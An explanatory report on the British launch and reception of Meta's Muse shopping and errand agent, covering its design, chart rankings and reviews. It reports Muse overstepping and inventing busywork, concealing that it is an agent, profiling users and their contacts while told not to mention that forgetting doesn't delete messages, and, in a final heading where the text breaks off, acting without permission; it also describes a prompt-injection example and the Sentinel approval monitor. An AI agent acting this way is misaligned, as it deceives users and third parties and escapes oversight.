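# How Meta's Muse agent was received in the UK in its first weeks, November to December 2026

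## What Muse is and what launched in Britain

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. People ask it in ordinary language to do errands, such as buying a present, booking a train or sending an email, and it carries them out on websites and in other apps. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the United Kingdom on 24 November, three days before Black Friday. In the Politico report *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, Clifton (2026) called it the first AI agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the country, and expected regulators to watch it carefully. By early December the app had climbed the British download charts, reviewers had tried it on real errands, and regulators, retailers and advertisers had begun to respond.

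### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot for present ideas for a nine-year-old gets a list, perhaps with prices and links, and then has to open the shop, choose and pay. An AI agent carries out the task itself. Evan Ratliff, who has run a company staffed by AI agents, told Scientific American that an agent is a chatbot with some autonomy to accomplish a goal. In his example, a person gives the agent a destination, a date and a card number, and tells it to buy a plane ticket.

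Chatbots and agents are both built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a fitting continuation. A chatbot's output goes to the screen for a person to read, while some of an agent's output consists of commands to open a page, type into a search box or click a button. Other software executes each command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user. This makes mistakes more serious, because an agent with the wrong delivery date may place an order before the user has the chance to check the date, as they could with a chatbot's answer.

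Developers were already using an agent called OpenClaw, but such tools had yet to catch on widely, as Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) noted in September. The article called Muse one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, a slightly more cautious description than Clifton's.

### How Muse works

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat window like a text thread, in which users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and adjust how it communicates. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a remote computer in a data centre, with its own web browser. Muse Spark, Meta's language model, supplies the commands. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that Muse has a file system, where it can keep documents, and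 a terminal, the text window through which programmers control a computer. Muse can use these to build small tools, such as a spending tracker.

The browser runs in the data centre, so closing the app does not stop the work. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company's American launch post, describes Muse continuing longer tasks and returning to the user when something changes or it needs approval. Muse also has a feature called Spaces for recurring work. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) notes that a standing request to look for a gift can continue after the chat in which it began has ended. An activity log records what Muse has done and which permissions it holds. Users can also view the browser session, take over the controls or stop the task.

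Muse can use outside services on a user's behalf through connected accounts, which the user has given it permission to use. The technology site tbreak lists connections for email, calendars, health and fitness services, smart-home tools, shopping, music and events. If a service has no public API (an official channel through which other software can connect to it), Muse instead uses the service's website through a browser, much as a person would, with login details that the user supplies.

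British shoppers can connect their accounts with some of Meta's retail and travel partners, so that Muse can retrieve a booking or reorder a usual shop. With other partners, Muse only navigates the public website. As GeekRadar observes, shoppers can therefore infer little from a familiar name on the partner list about how much of their shopping history Muse can see. Users can also limit what Muse does within a connected account, for example by letting it read email but not send any, and can change the access or disconnect the service later.

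Muse also stores details from earlier conversations and uses them later, sometimes to make suggestions that nobody requested. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and takes account of friends' dietary restrictions before the invitations go out. Users can tell Muse to forget particular details, but the friends whose dietary restrictions it has stored cannot.

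The last part of the design is the approval step, when Muse must get the user's permission before it continues. A second program, which Meta calls Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine but separately from Muse. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel monitors everything that leaves the machine and tries to match it to an existing policy that authorises it. When there is no match, the user gets a request for permission. Policies can come from the user or from the system itself, so a great deal goes through without a prompt, and users don't have to approve each page that Muse opens. Meta's standard examples of actions that do need the user's approval are sending an email and making a purchase. GeekRadar reports that, according to Meta, the user has to approve every order individually, even with a connected shop account or a stored card.

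A web page can contain text written to mislead AI models, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a product listing might include a hidden instruction for visiting agents to order ten. If the model wrote its own approval requests, prompt injection could make those requests misleading too. A Meta engineering executive has said that the requests go directly to the user without passing through the model, which would prevent this. A hostile page could still steer Muse towards a poor choice earlier in the task.

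### A Christmas present, from request to checkout

Suppose someone in Leeds wants size 9 slippers for their father, for under £40 and delivered by 20 December. Based on what Meta and GeekRadar describe, the errand would go roughly as follows.

1. **Setting up.** Before any shopping starts, the user decides what Muse may reach. They might connect an account at one shop, which lets Muse look up earlier orders, and save a card and delivery address with a payment service. They might let Muse read their email but not send any. None of this authorises a purchase.

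2. **The request.** The user types the size, the price limit and the deadline. That gives Muse a job to do, and permission to go looking. If the father's shoe size came up in a conversation last month, memory may supply it.

3. **Comparing shops.** Muse opens retailers' websites in its own browser and checks sizes, prices and delivery estimates. The user can close the app at this stage. Should a site require a login, Muse needs the user's credentials, and handing those over is a permission of its own.

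4. **Filling the basket.** Muse picks a pair and prepares the order. The user has not yet committed to anything, and a change of mind still only means editing a basket.

5. **Approval.** Muse stops and presents the order. The user looks at the item, the size, the seller, the total and the promised arrival date, then approves or refuses. This is the permission to spend money, and it covers this order alone. A second pair the next day needs a second approval.

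6. **Payment.** Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. One of Link's payment routes creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, so the real card number never reaches the agent. At shops that support Shop Pay, the equivalent from the e-commerce company Shopify, the order can use the payment and delivery details that the shopper already keeps there.

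If the user then wants Muse to email their sister that the slippers are on their way, they must grant it permission to send email, and Muse checks with them again before sending the message.

Neither Meta's post nor GeekRadar's account describes a mechanism that enforces the £40 limit. The limit is part of the request, so the model has to follow it, and if it doesn't, the user has to notice at the approval step. Link's virtual card restricts spending to the order as approved. This protects against a shop or a thief charging the card for something else, but not against the user approving an order over £40. No payment safeguard will catch an item in the wrong size at the right price either, and GeekRadar makes much the same point about shoes. The approval step works only if the user checks each order carefully, and they may be less careful by the twelfth present of the evening.

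### Meta's claims about safety and privacy

An agent that reads email and holds logins needs more trust than a chatbot does, and Meta has devoted much of its publicity to earning that trust. Meta says that the virtual machine keeps each user's Muse separate from other users', and that passwords and payment details are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. It also says that these protections are the first of their kind and that no other agent provides them, but the post doesn't compare Muse with other agents.

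Meta promises that Muse does not share conversations, or the data on the virtual machine, with its ad systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* sets this promise beside the fact that Meta built the world's largest behavioural advertising business, which is a fair reason to read the wording closely. The promise does not cover what a shop learns from an order or what it does with that information. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's AI models, but the data is available for training until they do.

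The same engineering executive acknowledged that Meta could technically look at users' Muse data, although company policy forbids it. In September Meta said that it would introduce a Muse Confidential VM later in the year, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". In the standard version, then, users depend on Meta following its own policy to keep their data private from the company. Many online services work this way, but few of them hold a person's inbox, shopping accounts and calendar in one place.

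Days before the British launch, Reuters reported that Muse had mixed up users' bank details while Meta's employees were testing it, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026). Internal testing is meant to find such faults, and the report does not show that the released product has this one. But the separate virtual machines are supposed to keep each user's information away from others, and Meta's description of the design is not evidence that it works every time.

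### The British launch

Muse reached Britain fairly late in its rollout. ABC News reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that the American release on 8 September was for people aged 18 and over. The release covered iOS, Android and the web, and people could also talk to Muse in WhatsApp.

After the United States, Muse launched in Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia and Singapore. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026), published in *Business Matters* on 9 November, reported that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, and that regulators were already flagging risks to consumers. Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, eleven weeks after the American release.

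In Britain too, Muse is only for people aged 18 and over, who can use it through apps for iPhone and Android, on the web at muse.ai, or inside WhatsApp. WhatsApp may turn out to matter most, since a great many British people already have it open all day. Meta's publicity stressed users' control over the agent. Its UK country director, Shruti Dube, said in a statement that Faisal quotes that millions of Britons would now have access to an agent "that they control".

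Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for heavier use. The launch-day reports by Faisal and GeekRadar give no price in pounds and no limit on free use, so the nearest guide is the American terms. The paid plans there are Power, at $20 a month, and Maximum, at $100, and TechRepublic reported that Meta expected most people to stay on the free tier. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* put the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week. A token is a fragment of text, usually a bit shorter than an English word. An agent uses tokens on every page it reads and at every turn of its loop, so it is hard to tell how many errands the allowance covers. Meta may also have set a different allowance in Britain.

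Muse supported Shop Pay and Link in Britain from the first day, whereas Shop Pay was still "coming soon" when Muse launched in the United States. Muse's voices also include a range of British accents. Support for PayPal and Meta's AI glasses was still to come in Britain, and the American launch had also lacked support for the glasses.

It is unclear whether Link's purchase protections cover orders from British shops. In September, Meta advertised these protections as part of the American product: free cover for lost or damaged items and for price drops, free returns, and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. The British launch reports from GeekRadar and Faisal describe Link's virtual card but don't mention the protections.

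The clearest shortfall is in phone calls. PCMag reported in November that Muse could call only US businesses. This hardly matters for the slippers, because a website is enough. But British users still have to call for themselves to book a table at a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone, or to check whether the local branch has a size 9 in stock.

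## Muse in the UK app charts

Within days of its British launch, Muse may have ranked first among free apps on Google Play and second on Apple's App Store in the UK. These rankings come from *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026), an article by AiSeek, a site that generates news summaries by machine. The article credits the rankings to The Guardian and places them in the United States, although it is about the British launch, so it is unclear which country's charts they describe.

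AiSeek may have named the wrong country, because the American reports from September never show Muse in that pair of positions. On 10 September it was second on the App Store but far down Google's rankings. By 19 September it was first in both stores, and it was still first in both on 27 September. Another app could have overtaken it on the iPhone by late November, in which case AiSeek has the right country. A British newspaper covering a British launch might have quoted either country's chart. The British positions are therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

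AiSeek gives no date for these chart positions. It first published its summary on 27 November, three days after the launch, so if the positions are British, Muse reached them almost at once. AiSeek doesn't name the app above Muse on the App Store or say how long Muse stayed second. The app above it may have been ChatGPT, which Muse displaced in the United States, or GOV.UK One Login, which people use to sign in to government services. One Login was the top free app and ChatGPT was second in Apple's *Top Charts*, an undated snapshot of the British App Store that doesn't include Muse.

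### What a top free chart measures

A top free chart ranks the free apps in one country's store, largely by recent downloads. Apple and Google each run their own charts and don't publish the exact formulas. The analytics firm Similarweb, on a page about an unrelated app (*The Metaverse & Me app analytics for December 30*), describes store rank only as "based on multiple parameters set by Google and Apple".

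The charts give heavy weight to recent downloads, so they favour apps that are new or suddenly needed over apps that everyone already has. In Apple's British snapshot, Google Maps is 16th and an app for identifying birds is 19th. The pub company Greene King's app is in the top 25 but WhatsApp is not, though far more people surely open WhatsApp each day. Most people in Britain who want WhatsApp installed it years ago. Meta's chatbot app, Meta AI, is 20th, so second place for Muse would be much higher than Meta's name alone had taken its other assistant.

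Chart positions can also change quickly. Tech Dev Notes' *Movers* (2026), which tracks the American charts, recorded Spotify falling 14 places to 45th on the iPhone between consecutive snapshots, while Google Docs climbed 14 places to 59th. Demand for the two apps had presumably not changed that much. Swings of this size make an undated position hard to interpret, because the app may have held it for a week or only for an afternoon.

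A download counts towards the chart whether the person uses Muse every day or deletes it the same evening. Retention is the share of new users who are still using an app after a set time. According to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026), the market research firm Sensor Tower put Muse's seven-day retention in the United States at 30%, which usually means that three in ten new users opened the app on the seventh day after installing it. Some of the others may have come back later or moved to Muse on the web, but a good many had evidently tried the app and lost interest.

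The app store charts also miss people who use Muse through its website or WhatsApp, since they don't need to download the app. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ агент Muse від Meta тепер є додатком №2 у США*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, points out the same gap in Sensor Tower's download estimates. Because WhatsApp is so common in Britain, the gap could be larger there than in the United States. The charts could overstate Muse's popularity by counting people who have stopped using it, or understate it by missing people who never needed the app.

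### The effect of Meta's promotion

The charts also don't distinguish people who sought out Muse from those Meta steered towards it. Meta promotes Muse across its other apps, including Instagram and WhatsApp, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a machine summary of WIRED's review. Very few companies can promote a new app to so many people without paying for the space.

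Meta has also paid to advertise Muse. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first three weeks of October. Over the same period, Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands ranked by how often people saw their advertisements. EconoTimes cautions that the percentages don't show how many dollars Meta spent.

Begeek's *Muse* (2026), a French report from late September, argues from the numbers that the app's growth did not appear to come from advertising alone. It partly credits new features that Meta announced at Connect, its annual conference. That may be right, but download figures can't confirm it because they don't separate installs prompted by advertising from those prompted by a friend's recommendation. Retention is better evidence, since it is much easier to get people to install an app through advertising than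 to keep them opening it. Muse kept a substantial minority of its new American users for at least a week.

All of these estimates are American. A high chart position in Britain would be less impressive if Meta had spent heavily on promoting Muse there or placed it prominently in British users' Instagram and WhatsApp.

### The American record

Muse launched in the United States eleven weeks before it reached the UK. In *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*, Sunil (2026) reported on 11 September that the app had passed 83,000 American iOS downloads, by Sensor Tower's estimate. This was a slow start for Meta. Threads had drawn more than 4.3 million American downloads on its launch day, and the Meta AI app had drawn 108,000 during its debut. Sunil relayed a suggestion from TechCrunch that the timing may have hurt, because Muse asks people to trust Meta with more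 of their personal data and came out days after the company had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with American states over alleged harms to consumers.

Muse ranked fourth on the American App Store on Wednesday 9 September, the day after its launch, and second on Thursday. On Google Play it ranked 338th, even within the Productivity category. An app can evidently rank high in one store and very low in the other, so Muse's British position in one store is not a reliable guide to a missing position in the other.

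Muse's downloads started at about half the pace of ChatGPT's app, which passed half a million American installs in just under a week when it came out in 2023. By the end of its first week, though, Muse had more than 900,000 downloads, according to ClawBeat's summary. If that total includes Android phones, the comparison slightly favours Muse, because ChatGPT's app was available only on Apple devices at first.

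On 18 September Muse overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the United States (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). It took first place on Google Play a day later, according to Begeek. CNBC reported that Muse was still ahead on the evening of 21 September, with more than 2.5 million downloads in under two weeks (cited in Slashdot, 2026, *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads*). On 22 September it also led the Canadian iPhone chart, followed by ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude (Quintet, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Hits #1 in Canada, Outpaces ChatGPT’s Early Downloads*). Muse was still first in both American stores on 27 September, according to Begeek, so it held first place on the App Store for at least nine days.

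CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) described the ranking as a sign that more consumers were trusting AI to save them time and money. But installing a free app takes very little trust, and the chart doesn't show how many users later made the harder decision to give Muse access to their inbox or card. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst whom CBS News interviewed, thought Muse was accelerating shopping by agent but wouldn't call it a tipping point.

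Muse passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days of its launch on 8 September, which EconoTimes reports only 11 other apps had done. It had averaged about 190,000 downloads a day up to 21 September, and needed about 280,000 a day after that to reach 10 million by 18 October. Downloads therefore sped up while Muse was taking a larger share of Meta's advertising, and no published figure separates the effect of the advertising from the effect of people liking the app.

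Daily active users, the people who use Muse on a given day, are the most informative measure of actual use. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports a rise from 2.1 million in early October to 5.2 million by the end of November. The starting date may be a little off, because The Media Leader also puts the 10 million downloads in early October, about two weeks before the end of EconoTimes' 40 days. Even so, the increase is clear enough, and it is better evidence of popularity than another week at the top of a chart, because a daily count leaves out people who tried Muse once and abandoned it.

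The Media Leader does not give a country for either figure. Muse became available in several more countries over those weeks, including Britain, and some of the three million extra daily users may live there. If so, the figures overstate how fast use grew among Americans, and an unknown share of the 5.2 million is British.

Given the daily figure, the 11 million American and Canadian users that Ingham reported probably include everyone who had ever signed up, even those who had since stopped using Muse. That total is only slightly above Sensor Tower's estimate of 10.2 million American downloads in October. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called Muse "one of our most successful launches ever". That is reasonable judging by downloads, but fewer than half as many people were using it each day.

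### How few downloads a high position can take

The first American figures give a rough idea of how many downloads second place on a chart may represent. Muse launched on a Tuesday and was second on the App Store by Thursday, with about 83,000 iOS downloads in total. That averages about 41,500 a day over two days, or about 28,000 if all three calendar days are counted.

Britain has roughly a fifth as many people as the United States. If the number of downloads needed to reach a given chart position is smaller in the same proportion, between 5,500 and 8,300 iPhone downloads a day could be enough for second place in Britain. This range illustrates how charts work and is not an estimate of how many people in Britain downloaded Muse.

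The real threshold could easily be higher or lower. It depends on how many downloads other apps get that day, and Muse launched in Britain in the week of Black Friday, when shopping apps were probably climbing too. Apple may also give extra weight to downloads in the latest few hours, or to a sudden jump. The American downloads may have been concentrated on the Thursday, in which case the rate needed for second place was higher than the average.

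The calculation shows that a top position is compatible with fairly modest download numbers, but it is also compatible with large ones. Between 10 and 21 September, as Muse rose from second to first in the United States, it averaged about 220,000 downloads a day. Some of the increase may come from Android phones, which the earlier count left out, but most of it is probably real. A fifth of that average would be about 44,000 downloads a day.

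An app that is first or second in Britain might be gaining 6,000 users a day or more than 40,000. At those rates, it would gain between about 50,000 and 400,000 users over the nine days from the launch to 3 December. If the American retention rate held in Britain, about 15,000 to 120,000 of them would still be opening the app a week after installing it. This range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but a chart position can't support a much narrower one.

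### The missing British total

On 3 December, The Media Leader wrote that it was not yet clear how many users Muse had in the UK. No later total has emerged. The "millions" in Meta's launch statement referred to how many people could use Muse, as AiSeek notes.

An estimate of British downloads from a firm such as Sensor Tower would narrow the range, but it would still leave out people who use Muse in WhatsApp. Meta can presumably count those people too, and its number of daily active users in Britain would be the most useful figure it could publish. That figure would be more informative in late January than in early December, because some people will have installed Muse for Christmas shopping, and it will take a few weeks after Christmas to see how many have kept it.

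## What British reviewers found

Download figures can't show whether Muse does an errand well. Hands-on accounts are better evidence, but several British reports in launch week described the product without trying it. Two hands-on accounts come from a journalist who had used Muse for about a fortnight and from the maker of a website for looking up bin days, who tested it through a friend in the United States before it reached Britain. Two people are far too few to represent Muse's British users, and both probably know more about technology than most of those users.

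### Jonathan Bell's fortnight with Muse

Jonathan Bell writes about technology for the design magazine Wallpaper. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, Bell (2026) describes having had the app for "the past couple of weeks" by 28 November. Muse had opened to the British public only four days earlier, so Bell must have started about ten days before most British users could, perhaps with a press preview. Meta may have changed some details before the launch.

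Bell calls Muse a more human-like version of the AI agent, with a chatty manner that hides how much it is doing. Other companies have given their assistants a personality, but Bell thinks the stakes are higher with Meta. Bell also sees the phone app as a taster for the Muse Charm, a pocket-sized Meta device that should reduce people's need for a phone or laptop. Bell suspects that securing a steady income for companies like Meta may be a more important aim than making life easier.

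The article's sharpest criticisms are that Muse can overstep, push its way into conversations, defer too much to the user and invent busywork. Bell presents these as the "general consensus" about Muse rather than as a record of what happened during the fortnight. American reviewers had been writing about Muse for eleven weeks, so much of that consensus is presumably theirs. Treating Bell's list as British confirmation of the American complaints may therefore mean counting the same complaints twice. The list is still a little evidence of Bell's own view, because a reviewer who had found Muse discreet and undemanding would probably not have repeated it.

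The complaint about busywork is plausible, since Muse can make suggestions unprompted. If it finds a friend's birthday in the calendar, it might offer to compare presents, find a restaurant and draft an invitation. A user who had only meant to send a card then has three offers to consider, but one who had forgotten the birthday might be grateful for them.

Meta is unlikely to remove this behaviour, because it may be part of Muse's appeal. AiSeek, citing The Guardian, attributes Muse's rapid spread to its proactive design and to the fact that it runs in the cloud. The download figures can't test that interpretation. If it is right, the feature criticised in Bell's consensus also attracts some users.

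### A British errand, tested from America

Tom Loosemore built WhenIsBins, a tool for finding British bin collection dates, partly to learn how AI agents behave when they use a service. *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a small test on the last weekend of September. Muse was not yet available in Britain, so Loosemore asked a friend in the United States to have Muse find the collection dates for the friend's brother in the UK.

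Muse could get the answer from WhenIsBins through the ordinary website, the API, or an MCP server, which uses a common standard to let AI agents find and use a service's functions. Muse used the website, moving through it as a person would.

This is a little surprising, because Muse's browser is supposed to be useful mainly where a service has no public API, and this service had both an API and a connection designed for agents. Perhaps the browser was the easiest choice, since it works on almost any site without the user setting anything up. But it can be less reliable, because a redesigned page may confuse an agent, whereas an API normally returns the date in a fixed format. One test can't show how often Muse makes this choice.

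Loosemore was more concerned that Muse did not declare itself to be an agent. A program can do this in the short description that a browser sends when it requests a page. A group of large banks had recently published principles for shopping by AI agent. The first is that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an agent is helping and on whose behalf. Muse did not meet that standard on WhenIsBins, although looking up a bin day is not really a transaction.

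Mistaking an agent for a person does little harm on a bin collection website, but it matters more to a bank or shop, which may need to establish whether the customer saw the terms if an order goes wrong. Loosemore suggests that liability may be one reason Muse doesn't identify itself.

Loosemore also passes on a stronger claim, from people who had looked more closely, that Muse actively hides what it is. The bin test shows only that Muse didn't identify itself on one occasion. It could have been deliberately disguised, or it could have been using an ordinary browser with nothing added to identify the agent.

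### The Week and The Guardian

The Week, a news digest, covered the British launch in an explainer, *Muse: your personal AI assistant* (2026). Its subheading suggests that Muse "could be revolutionary". That judgement rests on what the product is meant to do, which The Week lists as sending emails, booking holidays, managing a calendar, buying groceries, analysing a monthly budget and waiting on hold.

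The last of these may disappoint British readers, because Muse can only call American businesses and so probably couldn't wait on hold to a British energy supplier or GP surgery. A test in Britain would have revealed this quickly, but a list of features doesn't, especially when the product has been on sale abroad for months and most writing about it describes the American version.

The Week also describes the American and Canadian total of 11 million as downloads, which is a safer word than Ingham's earlier "users".

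*Muse: A do-it-all AI assistant at your fingertips* (2026) appeared in the American edition of The Week on 5 October, seven weeks before the British launch, so it is not a British verdict. Its subheading calls Muse "genuinely impressive", but the quotation marks are The Week's own, which suggests that the praise is someone else's.

AiSeek's summary attributes several facts about Muse to The Guardian. It also relays the newspaper's account of regulators' concerns and a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, about the difficulty of controlling far more intelligent systems. None of the material AiSeek credits to The Guardian comes from a test, so it is useful as background to the launch but doesn't add another reviewer to Bell and Loosemore.

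### Tasks, supervision, manner and access

These accounts contain very little evidence about whether Muse completes its tasks, and not enough to estimate how often it succeeds on British websites. Loosemore tested it with one errand on one website, and was more interested in the route Muse took than in the answer. The criticisms Bell repeats are about how Muse behaves around a task rather than whether it completes the task.

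There is slightly more evidence about supervision. If Muse creates busywork, users must spend time declining its suggestions or dealing with the results, as well as checking each order before they approve it. The bin collection-date lookup needed much less attention because reading a public web page doesn't commit the user to anything, though a wrong date could still mean a missed collection. A fair test of the time saved would compare doing an errand by hand with doing it through Muse, including time spent on instructions, checks and unwanted suggestions.

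Muse's manner is partly a matter of taste. Bell is wary of the cuddly mascot, while the American reviewer Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, found that Muse put new users at ease. Users who dislike the chattiness may be able to reduce it by adjusting Muse's personality, though this may not reduce the number of suggestions.

The complaint about deference is more serious than the one about chattiness. Too much agreement is mostly irritating in a chatbot, but an agent that agrees too readily could take a user to the checkout with a poor choice without objecting, leaving the approval step as the last chance to notice. An assistant can be both pushy and deferential if it volunteers too many jobs but accepts whatever the user says about each one.

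Bell argues most emphatically that Muse has no purpose until users give it access to their personal accounts. Bell lists permissions for email, calendar, messages, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and for some banking and shopping services.

Bell is right that an agent without access to private accounts would be much less useful, but the claim is too strong if taken literally. Muse needed none of those permissions to visit WhenIsBins, and it can compare slippers on public websites without access to anyone's inbox. Most people can do these errands themselves in a few minutes, though. Muse has more to offer when a job involves several private sources, such as finding a delivery date in an email, checking it against the calendar and rearranging the delivery.

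This also makes reviews of Muse hard to compare. A reviewer who refuses most permissions tests a weaker product and may find it disappointing for that reason, while one who grants them all sees more of what Muse can do but accepts a privacy risk that many readers would refuse. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, which appeared before the British launch, has a headline predicting that personal agents will probably "change the world". Readers who would never connect their inbox can't expect the same experience.

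## How the verdicts compare with earlier American tests

American reviewers had been using Muse for eleven weeks when it opened to the British public. They tried many more errands than Bell and Loosemore did, and some gave Muse access to their inboxes or bank accounts. One reviewer couldn't get it to order a pizza, but another called it the most useful AI app they had ever used.

### Errands that worked

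*I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent* (Tan, 2026), written for The New York Times after two weeks of constant use, was one of the warmest reviews. Muse ordered groceries, scheduled meetings, booked dinners and set Tan's fantasy football lineups. It also phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member ID, answered a security question and waited on hold. About ten minutes into the call, it rang Tan and put the representative through.

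The phone call suited an agent well because most of a call like that is waiting, which takes time but no judgement. Tan took over once there was someone to talk to. Tan had to trust Muse with a lot, though. According to The Week's American edition, Tan connected it to bank accounts, Gmail, Google Docs, Ticketmaster and OpenTable. Muse still checked with Tan before buying anything.

Radochia spent a week with Muse for the website Android Authority and gave it smaller jobs. Muse collected news stories every couple of hours and searched eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. Its first eBay list was poor, with items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then told it to show only new or excellent items with a fixed price, newest first, and the results became good enough to replace about 30 minutes of searching each evening. Muse also went through Radochia's Gmail and found an important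 message Radochia had missed.

Other reviewers had similar success with email and household admin. TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff let Muse find an overlooked email, help draft the reply and send it. Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager* describes how a family of five, whose appointments had been scattered across a phone, the fridge and sticky notes, became better organised than ever. Its *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks* is just as enthusiastic about routine jobs such as reminders and trip alerts.

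In most of these jobs, Muse found things or reminded people about them. Users can dismiss a poor eBay suggestion at a glance, so Muse can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having. A wrong order is a bigger problem, and Radochia was unsure about letting Muse buy anything.

### Errands that stalled

PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, tested Muse in its launch week on three errands: reordering six rolls of toilet paper from Amazon, ordering a pizza from Domino's and booking a table through the reservation service Resy. Muse completed none of them. PYMNTS attributed the failures to setting up access and a checkout that didn't go through, not to Muse's reasoning. Muse needed an Amazon login to see past orders, and separate authorisations for Gmail and the calendar.

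Reordering the toilet paper by hand took less than 30 seconds. The comparison is a little harsh, because a user only has to connect Amazon once. But if the setup takes ten minutes, the user would have to reorder toilet paper twenty times to make up the time, even if Muse then needed no attention at all.

MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, from an investment newsletter, covers only the first day but gives more detail about what went wrong:

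- **A holiday let.** Muse searched Airbnb for a house for eight adults and took the booking as far as payment. It then explained that it couldn't finish without the reviewer's Airbnb login.
- **A winter jacket.** Muse recommended one from Patagonia at a discount that had already ended, and corrected the price only when the reviewer asked to buy it. The reviewer suspected that Muse had used a product feed that retailers update about once a day.
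- **Deodorant from Amazon.** Muse had the order ready for payment, with delivery on 15 September. The reviewer looked in Amazon's own app and found the same product available within two days.
- **A takeaway.** Muse tried to log in to the delivery service DoorDash through the reviewer's Google account. Google asked the reviewer to confirm the login, the reviewer did so, and the process started again. After three rounds the reviewer gave up.

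The deodorant example is the most worrying of these for anyone relying on the approval step. Nothing in the order was wrong, so a careful user could have read every line and approved it. An approval request shows only what Muse has chosen, so the user has to look elsewhere to find out whether there was a better option.

Shopping also seems to use up the free allowance quickly. The MBI reviewer used 81% of a week's tokens in about a day, while Radochia's news, eBay and email jobs took about 6% a day. The free plan is generous for a few regular searches, but a day of heavy experimenting can use up most of it.

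### WIRED's objection

WIRED called Muse "Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me" in the headline of its review, but the reviewer, Reece Rogers, thought it browsed the web well. According to ClawBeat's summary, Muse made fewer errors than earlier agents, could change complicated online orders and was good at finding local deals on Facebook Marketplace. Rogers objected that Muse kept asking for more personal information and that users could edit its memory but not switch the memory off completely.

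The Week's American edition quotes Rogers's suspicion that each interaction was "a guise for me to upload more data about myself". Its subheading also borrows the words "genuinely impressive" from Rogers, who was describing only Muse's ability to browse, so the subheading sounds much warmer than the review. The article is a selection of opinions, with Tan on one side and Rogers on the other, and includes no test of its own.

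Muse's internal instructions give some support to Rogers's suspicion, which was an impression. Users can open these instructions in Muse's file browser, and Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed them. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats and emails, including disputes and alliances among friends. Each night it analyses the day's conversations. It also tries to infer goals that the user has never mentioned, and records which kinds of prompt the user responds to.

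Meta did not dispute these findings. It told Time that Muse remembers what matters to users so it can help them, and that they can tell it to forget things. But forgetting a detail doesn't necessarily delete the message where the user mentioned it, and Muse has instructions not to point this out. The note-taking itself is easier to defend, since an assistant has to remember a friend's allergy to plan a dinner around it.

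### Why the reviewers disagreed

The verdicts probably differ mainly because the reviewers chose different errands. The MBI Deep Dives reviewer liked Muse for some jobs and disliked it for others on the same day. Muse could search four Gmail accounts at once, which made it possible to find an old flight ticket and work out the date of a house move. No other assistant the reviewer used regularly could do this. For booking hotels and ordering food, the reviewer planned to keep using existing apps, which were already good. MBI Deep Dives suggests that Meta pays too much attention to jobs like these.

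The reviewers also differed in how much access they gave Muse and how they counted the effort of giving it. In another favourable review, *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) calls connected accounts the real key to the service. Tan connected a great many accounts and then had two weeks to benefit from them. PYMNTS counted the effort of connecting accounts as part of each errand, as a new user would. A longer test also gives the reviewer time to correct Muse. If Radochia had stopped after the first eBay list, the search would have looked like a failure.

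Some results depended on the website. The MBI reviewer reached the payment stage on Amazon on the first day, but Amazon blocked Muse soon after its launch (Bode, 2026, *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*). The same errand a few weeks later would have failed even if Muse had become better at shopping. The cause of the DoorDash loop is less clear, because Muse, DoorDash and Google's login checks were all involved.

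The last difference is over privacy, and better software won't remove it. Tan and Rogers roughly agreed that Muse was good at using the web and needed a lot of personal data. Tan thought it was worth sharing that data, but Rogers was much less comfortable doing so. Bode objects to handing everyday tasks to Meta at all, because of its advertising business. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) goes further and writes that most people don't trust Meta. Reece is a software developer giving an opinion without survey data, so we can't use it to estimate how many Americans share Rogers's discomfort.

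### Reports of Muse acting without permission

Three sets of reports describe Muse doing things its users say they never allowed. Many outlets repeated each set, which can make the evidence look broader than it is.

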